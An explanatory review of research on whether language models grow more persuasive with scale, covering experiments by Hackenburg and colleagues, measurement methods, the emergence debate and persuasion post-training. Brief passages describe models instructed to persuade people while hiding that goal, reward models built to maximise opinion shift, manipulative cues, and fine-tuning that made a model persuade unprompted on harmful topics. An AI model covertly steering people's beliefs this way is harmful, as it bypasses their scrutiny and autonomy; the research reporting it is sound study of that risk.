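# Whether language models become persuasive through general capability alone

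## The question and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since about 2022, researchers have tested whether text from these models changes people's opinions, typically by paying participants to read a message or hold a conversation and then asking them what they think. They have found that it often does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such experiments on politics, public health, marketing and charitable giving, and found that the systems frequently matched human persuaders and sometimes beat them.

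Many of the models in these experiments were general-purpose assistants that researchers told to be persuasive, without training them further. Larger models, meaning those with more parameters or trained with more computation, tended to be more persuasive. This ability might be a by-product of general capability, meaning whatever makes a model good at reasoning, recalling facts and writing code. Or it might require training aimed at persuasion, which a developer could choose not to do.

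### How developers build a language model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large corpus of text, such as web pages, books and code, and at every point assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The algorithm reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 0.11 if it was nine tenths.

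That formula has no term for a text's effect on its readers. The corpus of any large model will contain campaign speeches, advertisements, sermons and angry letters to newspapers, and a model that predicts them well has learned a good deal about how people argue. But the formula gives a speech from a losing campaign the same weight as one from a winning campaign.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so if a user asks it for an essay, it may produce more essay questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, compared 24 models as writers of short political messages. Raw pretrained models do this less reliably, so the researchers gave all 22 of their open models the same supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs.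 The examples were 10,000 instructions on varied subjects, each with a good answer. Commercial developers usually also use an approval reward, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

A model can learn to persuade at any of these points. Pretraining data includes persuasive text to imitate. A generic fine-tuning set can include requests for a speech or a cover letter. An approval reward can encourage persuasion in a less obvious way, because raters tend to prefer answers they find convincing, and may do so whether or not the answers are right.

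The direct way to make a model persuasive is to use a reward for persuasion itself, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They collected 56,283 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had argued about politics with British volunteers, and trained a reward model to predict from the transcript how far the person's opinion would move. In new conversations, the reward model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. Training of this sort, designed to make a model more persuasive, is called persuasion post-training. Outsiders cannot say whether commercial developers do anything like it, by design or by accident, because the companies do not publish what goes into their post-training.

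### Measuring a persuasive effect

To measure a model's persuasiveness, researchers have to show its text to people and see whether their opinions change. They also need a comparison group, because opinions change for other reasons too.

In an invented example, a thousand people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Researchers randomly assign 500 of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the closure. The other 500, the control group, do not talk to it. Then everyone rates the statement again. Both groups averaged 47 at the start, but afterwards the chatbot group averages 54 and the control group 48. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, 54 − 48 = 6 percentage points. The chatbot group rose by 7 points, but the control group rose by one without hearing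 any argument, and the chatbot group would presumably have done the same.

A percentage point on this scale is one hundredth of the distance between complete disagreement and complete agreement. It does not measure the percentage of people who changed their minds. An average shift of 6 points could mean that all 500 people moved by 6, or that 60 of them moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman and leaving lukewarm about beer. Researchers report gains in both percentage points and relative percentages, which causes confusion. If a rival chatbot achieved a shift of 9 points in the invented study, it would be 3 percentage points, or 50%, more persuasive.

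People differ from one another far more than any message moves them, so the estimates are noisy. Suppose that the ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 30 points. The estimate of 6 then has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the chatbot had some effect, but not to rank two chatbots whose effects differ by 1.5 points, which would take about 6,000 people per chatbot. Experiments on model size are therefore large, with 25,982 people in the single-message study of 2024 and 76,977 across the conversation experiments of 2025. Both teams also made their estimates more precise by adjusting for what they knew about participants beforehand, which was party, ideology and political knowledge in 2024 and the person's earlier rating of the same issue in 2025.

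The measured effect also depends on what the control group saw. In the single-message study the control group saw no message, and in the conversation experiments it had no persuasive conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and gave its control group information cards that favoured one side. Its effect is therefore what a conversation adds to reading slanted material, and is not comparable with an effect from a study whose control group read nothing. All of these numbers come from survey volunteers who gave their opinions soon after the message or chat. Simon's main argument is that winning people's attention outside a survey is the harder part.

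### Skill, use and manipulation

The experiments just described measure persuasive skill, which is how much a model changes people's views when instructed to persuade them. In the single-message study, for instance, the researchers asked each model for an argument of about 200 words to persuade readers to support a given policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, and in a skill test the intention is that of the researcher who writes the prompt.

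Persuasive use is a separate question of whether, and how often, a model tries to change a person's views in ordinary operation, whether or not it is asked to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for it in everyday advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions, simulated conversations between a user and each of five models, and had one of those five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same posts.

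Those figures are less alarming than they look. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the replies, and encouragement also counted, so a model was recorded as using a persuasion technique if it gave a reason for its advice or encouraged someone with depression. The users were simulated, so no real person's opinion could change. The audit is good evidence that models habitually write in a reasoned, evidence-citing style, but much weaker evidence that they are trying to change anyone's mind.

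A model's skill at persuasion is distinct from its tendency to attempt it. A model might persuade very well on request and never try otherwise, or it might push its views constantly and change nobody's mind. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately and found that how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on persuasion data about harmless topics made a model more inclined to persuade unprompted on controversial and harmful ones. Steering a model's internal activations towards particular personality traits did not reliably have this effect.

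Persuasion also needs to be distinguished from manipulation. A chatbot that argues for the car-free city centre is persuading if it cites air-quality measurements from a town that tried it, which the user can look up and dispute, but manipulating if it invents them. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that have to survive a person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately gets round that scrutiny by deceit or by exploiting a bias. They treat manipulation as one harmful kind of persuasion. Simon instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

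The wider usage fits the measurements better. A shift on a 0 to 100 scale, however large, does not show whether the argument was honest or manipulative, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". Detecting manipulation requires examining the text, as they did by counting manipulative cues. Counting cues also avoids the question of whether a language model can do anything deliberately.

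### Two senses of "emerges"

Writers on the subject often call persuasion an emergent ability of language models, which can mean two different things. It can mean that models acquire the ability without being trained for it, or that the ability is missing from small models and appears abruptly once models reach a certain size.

Technical papers mostly use "emergent" to describe abilities that appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collected dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero through several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues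 concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, say as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer is $k$ tokens long and gets credit only when every token is right, its average score is about $p^k$, provided the tokens are roughly independent. For a five-token answer, as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight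 line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Small test sets make the problem worse. At $p = 0.3$ the all-or-nothing score is about a quarter of one percent, so a test of a hundred questions will usually give a score of zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

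That did not end the dispute. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improves while accuracy is still at chance. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, which also occur on classification tasks where partial credit is not an issue. Schaeffer and colleagues had made some of those jumps vanish by switching to the Brier score, a squared-error measure of the probabilities a model assigns. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average (lower is better), and one that always gives each option equal probability scores 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Emergent Abilities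 in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the remaining question of definition, whether an ability that jumps on a coarse measure and climbs steadily on a fine one should count as emergent at all. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

Whether persuasive skill comes with general capability concerns the first sense, arising without training for it, and does not depend on how that dispute ends. An ability can arise untrained and still grow gradually, and experiments on model size have found gradual gains. Wei and colleagues connect the two senses at one point, when they remark that the tasks in question are not explicitly included in pretraining. Noels and colleagues call persuasion an "emergent capability" without claiming any threshold.

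### What "without targeted training" can mean

The phrase excludes more or less depending on how strictly one takes it. There are at least three readings:

- *No persuasion reward*: nobody chose training data, or a reward, in order to make the model persuasive.
- *No approval reward*: in addition, no part of training rewarded answers because people liked, chose or accepted them.
- *No persuasive text*: in addition, the pretraining corpus contained no speeches, advertisements, opinion columns or other writing meant to convince.

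Existing experiments can test the "no persuasion reward" reading reasonably well because they include chat-tuned models, which are open models that a research team has put through the same generic conversational training. The single-message study trained each model on 10,000 examples, and Hackenburg and colleagues used 100,000 in their 2025 conversation experiments. The 2024 team state that they made no attempt to optimise any model for persuasiveness. If these models persuade, they do so even though nobody set out to make them persuasive. Models that developers post-trained themselves, such as GPT-4o or xAI's Grok-3, cannot be used for this test because nobody outside the companies knows what their training rewarded.

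The evidence is only partial on the "no approval reward" reading. The chat-tuned models learned by imitation, with no human ratings at that stage. But the 2024 team's examples came from GPT-4 Alpaca, a dataset of answers written by GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. The models that imitated those answers could have picked up whatever GPT-4 had learned from the ratings about pleasing or convincing people. The 2024 team's pilot comes closest to a direct comparison. It compared three generically tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B with the version that Meta had post-trained by its own methods, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness among 2,325 participants. But the pilot used one small model and 30 messages per version, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

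None of these experiments tests the "no persuasive text" reading. They compare models that differ in size and in the amount of pretraining text, but no team removed the persuasive writing from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. It is unclear what such a corpus would look like, because so much ordinary prose, from product reviews to scientific papers, is written to persuade.

The inference examined here relies on the "no persuasion reward" reading. It goes from the finding that larger and more capable models persuade better, although nobody set out to make them persuasive, to the claim that persuasive skill comes with general capability. The conclusion is that a developer who never rewards persuasion may still end up with a system that can persuade. This is only about skill, not about whether such a system would try to persuade anyone unasked.

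## Model size and the persuasiveness of a single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether persuasive skill grows with model size. The researchers gave 24 models of different sizes the same generic training, asked each for the same short texts, and compared how far the texts moved readers. The article is the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 preprint. The main estimates are the same, but the article also compares several possible curves relating size to persuasiveness and gives a more cautious explanation of why the larger models did better.

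### The experiment

Twenty-two of the models were open and came from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. A developer releases a family in several sizes, usually with similar designs and pretraining text, so a comparison within a family comes close to varying size alone. All 22 received the same fine-tuning on 10,000 generic examples. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers had to use as released.

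Each model wrote three messages for each of ten positions on American policy, for a total of 720 messages. The positions included work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), tighter border restrictions, and letting convicted felons vote. The researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had shown that people could be persuaded, and on which neither party's supporters held extreme views on average. The effects may therefore be larger than on a typical political issue. The 200-word prompts did not describe the reader or suggest a strategy.

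The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each was assigned one issue. 75% read a message from a model, 5% read one written by a human, and 20% were a control group that read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the position.

The team split the readers of model-written messages equally among four size classes. Fourteen models shared the smallest class, and only two were in each of the top two classes. Each small model therefore had about 350 readers and each of the four largest had about 2,400, so the estimates for individual small models are much noisier.

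The researchers estimated how much each message changed its readers' views compared with the control group. They then combined these estimates in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones, and fitted a line relating the effect to model size.

### The logarithmic relation

The fitted line is

$$\text{effect}(N) = 5.77 + 1.26\,\ln(N/N_0)$$

where $N$ is a model's number of parameters and $N_0$ is the average size in the sample. The 95% interval runs from 4.07 to 7.48 points for the average effect and from 0.65 to 1.87 for the slope.

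Because the relation is logarithmic, multiplying a model's size by a given factor adds the same number of points whatever the starting size. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10). Given the uncertainty in the slope, the gain from a tenfold increase could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 4.3 points. Each extra parameter adds less as models grow. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds about 0.9 points, while the same gain for a model with 150 billion parameters requires another 150 billion.

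Hackenburg and colleagues give $N_0$ as 37.9 billion, which appears to be the ordinary average of the parameter counts, pulled upwards by a few very large models. Fourteen of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the average on a logarithmic scale cannot be above about 18 billion. If the line passes through 5.77 at the logarithmic average instead, the expected effect at any given size is about a point higher than the formula gives with 37.9 billion. Differences between sizes stay the same because they depend only on the slope.

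The researchers describe the frontier models of the time as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller, which understates the effect of size in their fitted line. The line's gain of 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size is half the average effect. Between a 7-billion-parameter model and one of 300 billion, the size they assumed for the two closed models, the gap is 4.7 points. They also compared models directly and found that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B or Llama-2-13B. But only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on that comparison would be more than 3 points either way, before accounting for chance variation in the 30 messages each model wrote. The comparisons show that some small models did well, but they cannot rule out a real gap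 of several points.

Persuasiveness also varied for reasons other than model size. After allowing for the model, its size and the issue, the standard deviation between individual messages was 3.42 points, so a message one standard deviation better than average gained more than a tenfold increase in model size would add. Models of the same size differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points.

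In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the slope also varied across issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is large relative to the average of 1.26. A tenfold increase in size would add 4.9 points on an issue one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.9 on an issue one standard deviation below. Affirmative action was at the low end, with a small average effect and little gain from size. Privatising veterans' healthcare had a much larger average effect and a steeper slope.

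They suggest two explanations for this. Size might matter more on some issues than on others, or it might raise persuasiveness by a similar proportion everywhere, which would add more points on issues where people are easier to persuade. The estimates are too uncertain to tell which is right. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope with model size is 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86.

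The overall association between model size and persuasiveness held when the researchers adjusted for model family, when they left out the smallest model (Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent), and when they assumed that the closed models had a trillion parameters or more. Parameter count also predicted persuasiveness much better than the number of pretraining tokens did.

The open models were not trained to persuade, but they still persuaded readers, and the larger ones were generally more persuasive. Several small models did about as well as the human-written messages, which the researchers had picked because an earlier study found them persuasive. None of the 24 models did significantly better than those messages.

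### Task completion

Why did size help at all? To investigate, Hackenburg and colleagues scored every message on its length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and share of moral and emotional words. They also gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point for each of these criteria:

- *Legibility*: the spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct.
- *Topic*: the message is mostly about the assigned issue.
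- *Side*: the message mostly argues for the assigned position.

Two authors scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4 then scored all 730 messages, including the ten written by humans, after matching the hand scores 96% of the time. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the intended side.

Of all these features, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two frontier models had perfect scores. Adding task completion to the meta-analysis shrank the effect of model size towards zero and made it non-significant, while task completion remained significant.

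A larger model could be more persuasive on average only because it writes usable messages more often. Suppose that a usable message, meaning a coherent one that argues the assigned side, moves readers by 9 points and any other message doesn't move them at all. A small model that writes a usable message 60% of the time will average 5.4 points, and a large one that does so 95% of the time will average about 8.6. The large model looks more persuasive, but the small model's usable messages work just as well, so controlling for the share of usable messages would remove the difference.

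If the real models behaved like this, a model that learned to follow an instruction and write a coherent paragraph would also learn to write a persuasive short message. This would strongly support the idea that persuasiveness is a by-product of general training. It would also mean that persuasiveness stops increasing once a model can do the task reliably.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first looks, and the paper's wording became more cautious between the two versions. In the preprint's abstract, task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while in the published abstract, the models' improved coherence and consistency "may mediate" it. A mediator is an intermediate step in a causal chain, so here greater size would improve task completion, which would make the messages more persuasive. Showing mediation is much harder than showing that an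 association vanishes after adjusting for a variable.

The researchers assigned people to messages at random, but they could not randomly assign models a size or a task-completion score. Anything else that improves along with task completion could therefore explain why some models were more persuasive. Larger models might, for example, also have learned more relevant facts. A model that wanders off topic has probably learned little about Medicaid as well, and 24 models are too few to separate the two effects confidently. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they say that readers should treat the conclusion as tentative. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, omits this caution from the account of the study on its website and presents task completion as the reason the frontier models did better.

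The score is also crude. A message gets full marks if it is readable, stays on topic and argues for the intended side, so a dull but clear school essay scores the same as an excellent campaign speech. The score can therefore capture the failures of small models but not better arguments from models that no longer fail.

### Whether persuasiveness is approaching a ceiling

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that there was an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could make static messages. A logarithmic relation does not imply a ceiling. The gain per added parameter shrinks, but each tenfold increase in size still adds 2.9 points, so extending the line from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion would add 5.8. The preprint's case for a ceiling therefore depended on the task-completion analysis. If larger models are more persuasive only because they complete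 the task more reliably, and the best models already complete it every time, then further increases in size would not make messages more persuasive.

As a second argument, the published article compares how well five curves fit the individual participants' ratings. The logistic and log-logistic curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, so they rise steeply and then level off towards a maximum. The saturating-growth curve also levels off, but without the S shape. The logarithmic curve and the power law keep rising indefinitely.

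AIC and BIC are standard scores of how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower is better, and BIC's penalty is much heavier than AIC's in a sample this large. For both, the table shows how far each curve's score is above the best curve's. The last column is the average error when the researchers left one model out, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the one left out.

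| Curve | Levels off? | AIC above best | BIC above best | Error on left-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The predicted gain from larger models depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues say that under the power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. Their preregistered logarithmic line, which they leave out of this comparison, implies a gain at least as large as the power law's.

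The data do not clearly favour a curve with a maximum. The log-logistic curve has a better AIC than the logarithmic one by a fair margin. Its BIC is better by only 1.5, which statisticians would normally treat as negligible, and the logarithmic curve has a better BIC than the logistic. The prediction errors are almost the same. In the main meta-analysis, the researchers also added squared and cubed terms to test for departures from the logarithmic line, and found none that were significant. The comparison of curves was exploratory, and the researchers acknowledge that they are uncertain which one is right.

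The evidence that persuasiveness levels off is stronger if the closed models are very large. When the researchers assume 1.7 trillion parameters for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus instead of 300 billion, the two S-shaped curves have a larger advantage in fit, with AIC gaps of 15 to 25. The larger assumption moves the same two results further to the right, which makes the curve look flatter. The researchers call 300 billion a conservative lower bound and cite unconfirmed reports for the larger number.

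However, the 1.7 trillion figure may be a count of total parameters, while the study defines size as the number of *active* parameters, meaning those that the model uses for a given token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes a leak according to which the original GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, mostly divided among 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each, and uses only two experts at a time. If the leak is right, GPT-4 has somewhat more than 222 billion active parameters, which is much closer to the 300 billion of the main analysis than to 1.7 trillion. The leak is unconfirmed, concerns GPT-4 rather than the Turbo version in the experiment, and does not cover Claude 3 Opus. Still, it is a reason to give more weight to the 300-billion results, where the evidence for a ceiling is weaker.

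The two closed models are the largest in the sample, so the top of the curve combines the effect of size with that of their developers' undisclosed post-training. If that training made them less persuasive, the experiment would underestimate the benefit of size. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because persuasion is close to skills that developers want, such as creative writing and argumentation, and damaging it would probably damage those too. They expect a worried developer to train its model to refuse political persuasion instead, and neither model refused. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate suppression, but post-training could also change persuasiveness by accident, in either direction. A cleaner test would use open models of several hundred billion parameters with the same generic training as the small ones. The largest open model in this experiment had 72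 billion.

A later result loosely fits the idea that the persuasiveness of static messages is levelling off. In their conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues included two groups of British participants who read a 200-word message instead of talking to a model. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9, although GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computation to pretrain. The GPT-4o figure may be wrong, because the researchers also report that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message moved people by about 7.2 points. There is no sign of a large gain with either figure. However, the two messages came from separate experiments, and the models differ in post-training as well as scale.

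### The limits of a 200-word text

Even if persuasiveness does level off in this setting, the limit could come from the format rather than the models. A 200-word text has room for only a few points. The human-written messages, chosen because they had worked before, did about as well as the best models' messages, as one would expect if there is a limit to how persuasive a short text can be. But with only one human message per issue, this evidence is only suggestive.

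Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at roughly 12 points on average across issues. They add that it could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade, and they leave more elaborate prompts to future work. Their participants were more liberal, Democratic and female than the American population. The researchers argue that if this affected the results, it most likely led them to overestimate all the effects similarly, which would not necessarily change the shape of the curve.

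The researchers limit their conclusion to one-off messages such as emails, adverts and social media posts, written without any information about the reader. They also think larger models plausibly have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text did not bring out. Answering a reader's objections is an obvious candidate, and an experiment in which nobody can reply to the message would not detect a difference in that ability.

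## Model size and persuasiveness in conversation

In their next experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in conversation. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had models of very different sizes argue with British adults about politics. Larger models were again more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about as much as the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation.

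### How the conversations worked

Each participant rated one political position, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions on a 0 to 100 scale (whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences) and wrote down their reasons. Then they talked to a model and answered the same questions again. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. Participants earned their fee after two, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

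The researchers told the model to persuade the person to support the position, to strengthen the person's support if they already agreed, and not to reveal this goal. For each conversation, they added one of eight prompts, chosen at random. With one prompt, the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could. With six others, it was instructed to use a specific strategy: supply facts and evidence, tell stories, draw out the person's own views before arguing, point to what other people think, appeal to the person's moral values, or borrow techniques from parliamentary debates. The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose. Each model's persuasive effect is an average over the prompts, so it depends less on whether one style suited that model. In some conversations the model had information about the person, which added only 0.43 points on average.

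Most of the control group also talked to a model, but about a harmless subject such as dogs, office work or digital books. The comparison therefore removes any effect of simply chatting with a model.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants. That total combines three experiments, and some people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 individuals. They were paid volunteers from Prolific, not a representative sample of the population, but weighting the results to match the census on age, sex and education made no substantive difference. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, at somewhat different rates across conditions. The main estimates were almost the same when the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed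 their minds.

### Effective compute

The single-message study measured a model's size by its number of parameters. Here the researchers used effective compute, an estimate of how many arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) a developer spent on pretraining. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in effective compute, because one may have processed far more text. For the open models, the figures in the paper follow a simple rule:

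$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens in pretraining. The six is a standard approximation. For every token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the paper's table. It also reproduces the table's figure for every other open model except Qwen1.5-110B, whose listed token count implies a third more compute than the table lists. This difference is very small on a logarithmic scale.

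Closed models are harder to place on the graph because their developers don't publish parameter or token counts. For most of them, the researchers used estimates by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said. Errors in these numbers would move the closed models left or right and change any slope that includes them.

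The 17 models range from Qwen1.5-0.5B, at 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, to Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, a more than 60,000-fold difference.

### What a tenfold increase in compute adds

For each experiment, the researchers estimated every model's persuasive effect relative to the control group. They then fitted a straight line through these estimates against the logarithm of effective compute, allowing for differences between the three experiments. They excluded conditions that used persuasion post-training.

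| Models in the fit | Extra points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| 10 chat-tuned models | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| 7 developer post-trained models | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The researchers planned the analysis of all 17 models in advance, but it is not the best test of scale because the models differ in post-training as well as size, and the fitted line cannot separate the two effects. Developers that spend more on pretraining may also spend more on post-training, which would make the slope too steep. An older, smaller model with unusually good post-training would make it too flat.

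The chat-tuned models avoid this problem. All ten, seven from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and three of Meta's Llama models, received the same generic fine-tuning. The researchers had removed conversations from the training data where an assistant refused a request or referred to itself as an AI. Differences in post-training therefore cannot explain why the larger models did better. The separate fit for chat-tuned models was not preregistered, but it gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale.

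For the December 2024 experiment, the fitted line for these models is

$$\text{effect}(C) = 0.43 + 1.83\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{21}}\right)$$

Llama-3.1-405B used about 51 times as much pretraining compute as Llama-3.1-8B. Meta pretrained both on the same number of tokens, so the whole increase comes from the parameters. The fitted line rises 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it predicts a gain of 1.83 × log₁₀(51) ≈ 3.1 points. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the gain could be between 2.4 and 3.8 points.

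The measured gap was 3.5 points in the December experiment (5.24 against 8.70) and 2.2 in the experiment that began in March 2025 (5.92 against 8.10). These results helped determine the line, so they are not an independent test of it. The March gap may also be a little too large, because some participants talked to the 405B model only under information-based prompts, which were the most persuasive. A separate table that seems to leave this group out gives 7.64 for the larger model and a gap of 1.7 points. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly one point.

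The two largest models by compute in the chat-tuned comparison are both Llamas, so if Meta's pretraining text was better than Alibaba's, some of the apparent effect of scale would come from the text. But mixing families did not create the trend, because Alibaba's Qwen models show a steep slope by themselves. From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, their compute rose 180-fold and their persuasive effect rose from 1.24 to 6.26 points, or about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute.

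The relationship may not be a straight line. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve and compared how well the line and the curve predicted models left out of the fit. For the chat-tuned models, the curve did slightly better, by a little under two standard errors, which the researchers considered too little to abandon the line. The estimates suggest that the gains shrink as compute grows. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, compute rose 23-fold and the effect rose 4.2 points, or 3.1 per tenfold increase. From Qwen1.5-7B to Llama-3-405B, compute rose 217-fold and the effect rose 3.3 points, or 1.4 per tenfold increase. These figures depend on which models are compared. If the gains do shrink, a slope of 1.83 is too high for predicting the effect of models larger than the largest tested.

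### Models as their developers released them

Among the seven developer post-trained models, effective compute predicts persuasiveness poorly. In the March experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved people by 8.45 points, although GPT-4o took about 15 times as much compute by Epoch's estimates. The slope for this group is 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, and its interval includes a small decline and, at the very top, the slope for the chat-tuned models. In a direct comparison, the two slopes differed by 1.39 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, which only just excludes zero.

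This doesn't show that scale stops mattering in commercial models, because seven models with different and undisclosed post-training are a weak test. One comparison in the December experiment shows how much post-training can matter at a fixed size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model moved people by 6.26 points with the researchers' own generic fine-tuning and by 8.68 points in Alibaba's chat version. The chat-tuned slope would predict the same 2.4-point gain from about 20 times more compute.

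The last experiment, which began in April 2025, tested four frontier models side by side:

| Model | Estimated compute (10²⁵ FLOPs) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 46 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 | 8.62 |

Grok-3 was 0.4 points more persuasive than the older version of GPT-4o but 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one. GPT-4.5 was also less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. If persuasiveness depended only on compute, Grok-3 would be the most persuasive model, and the slope for chat-tuned models would put it about 2 points ahead of both versions of GPT-4o.

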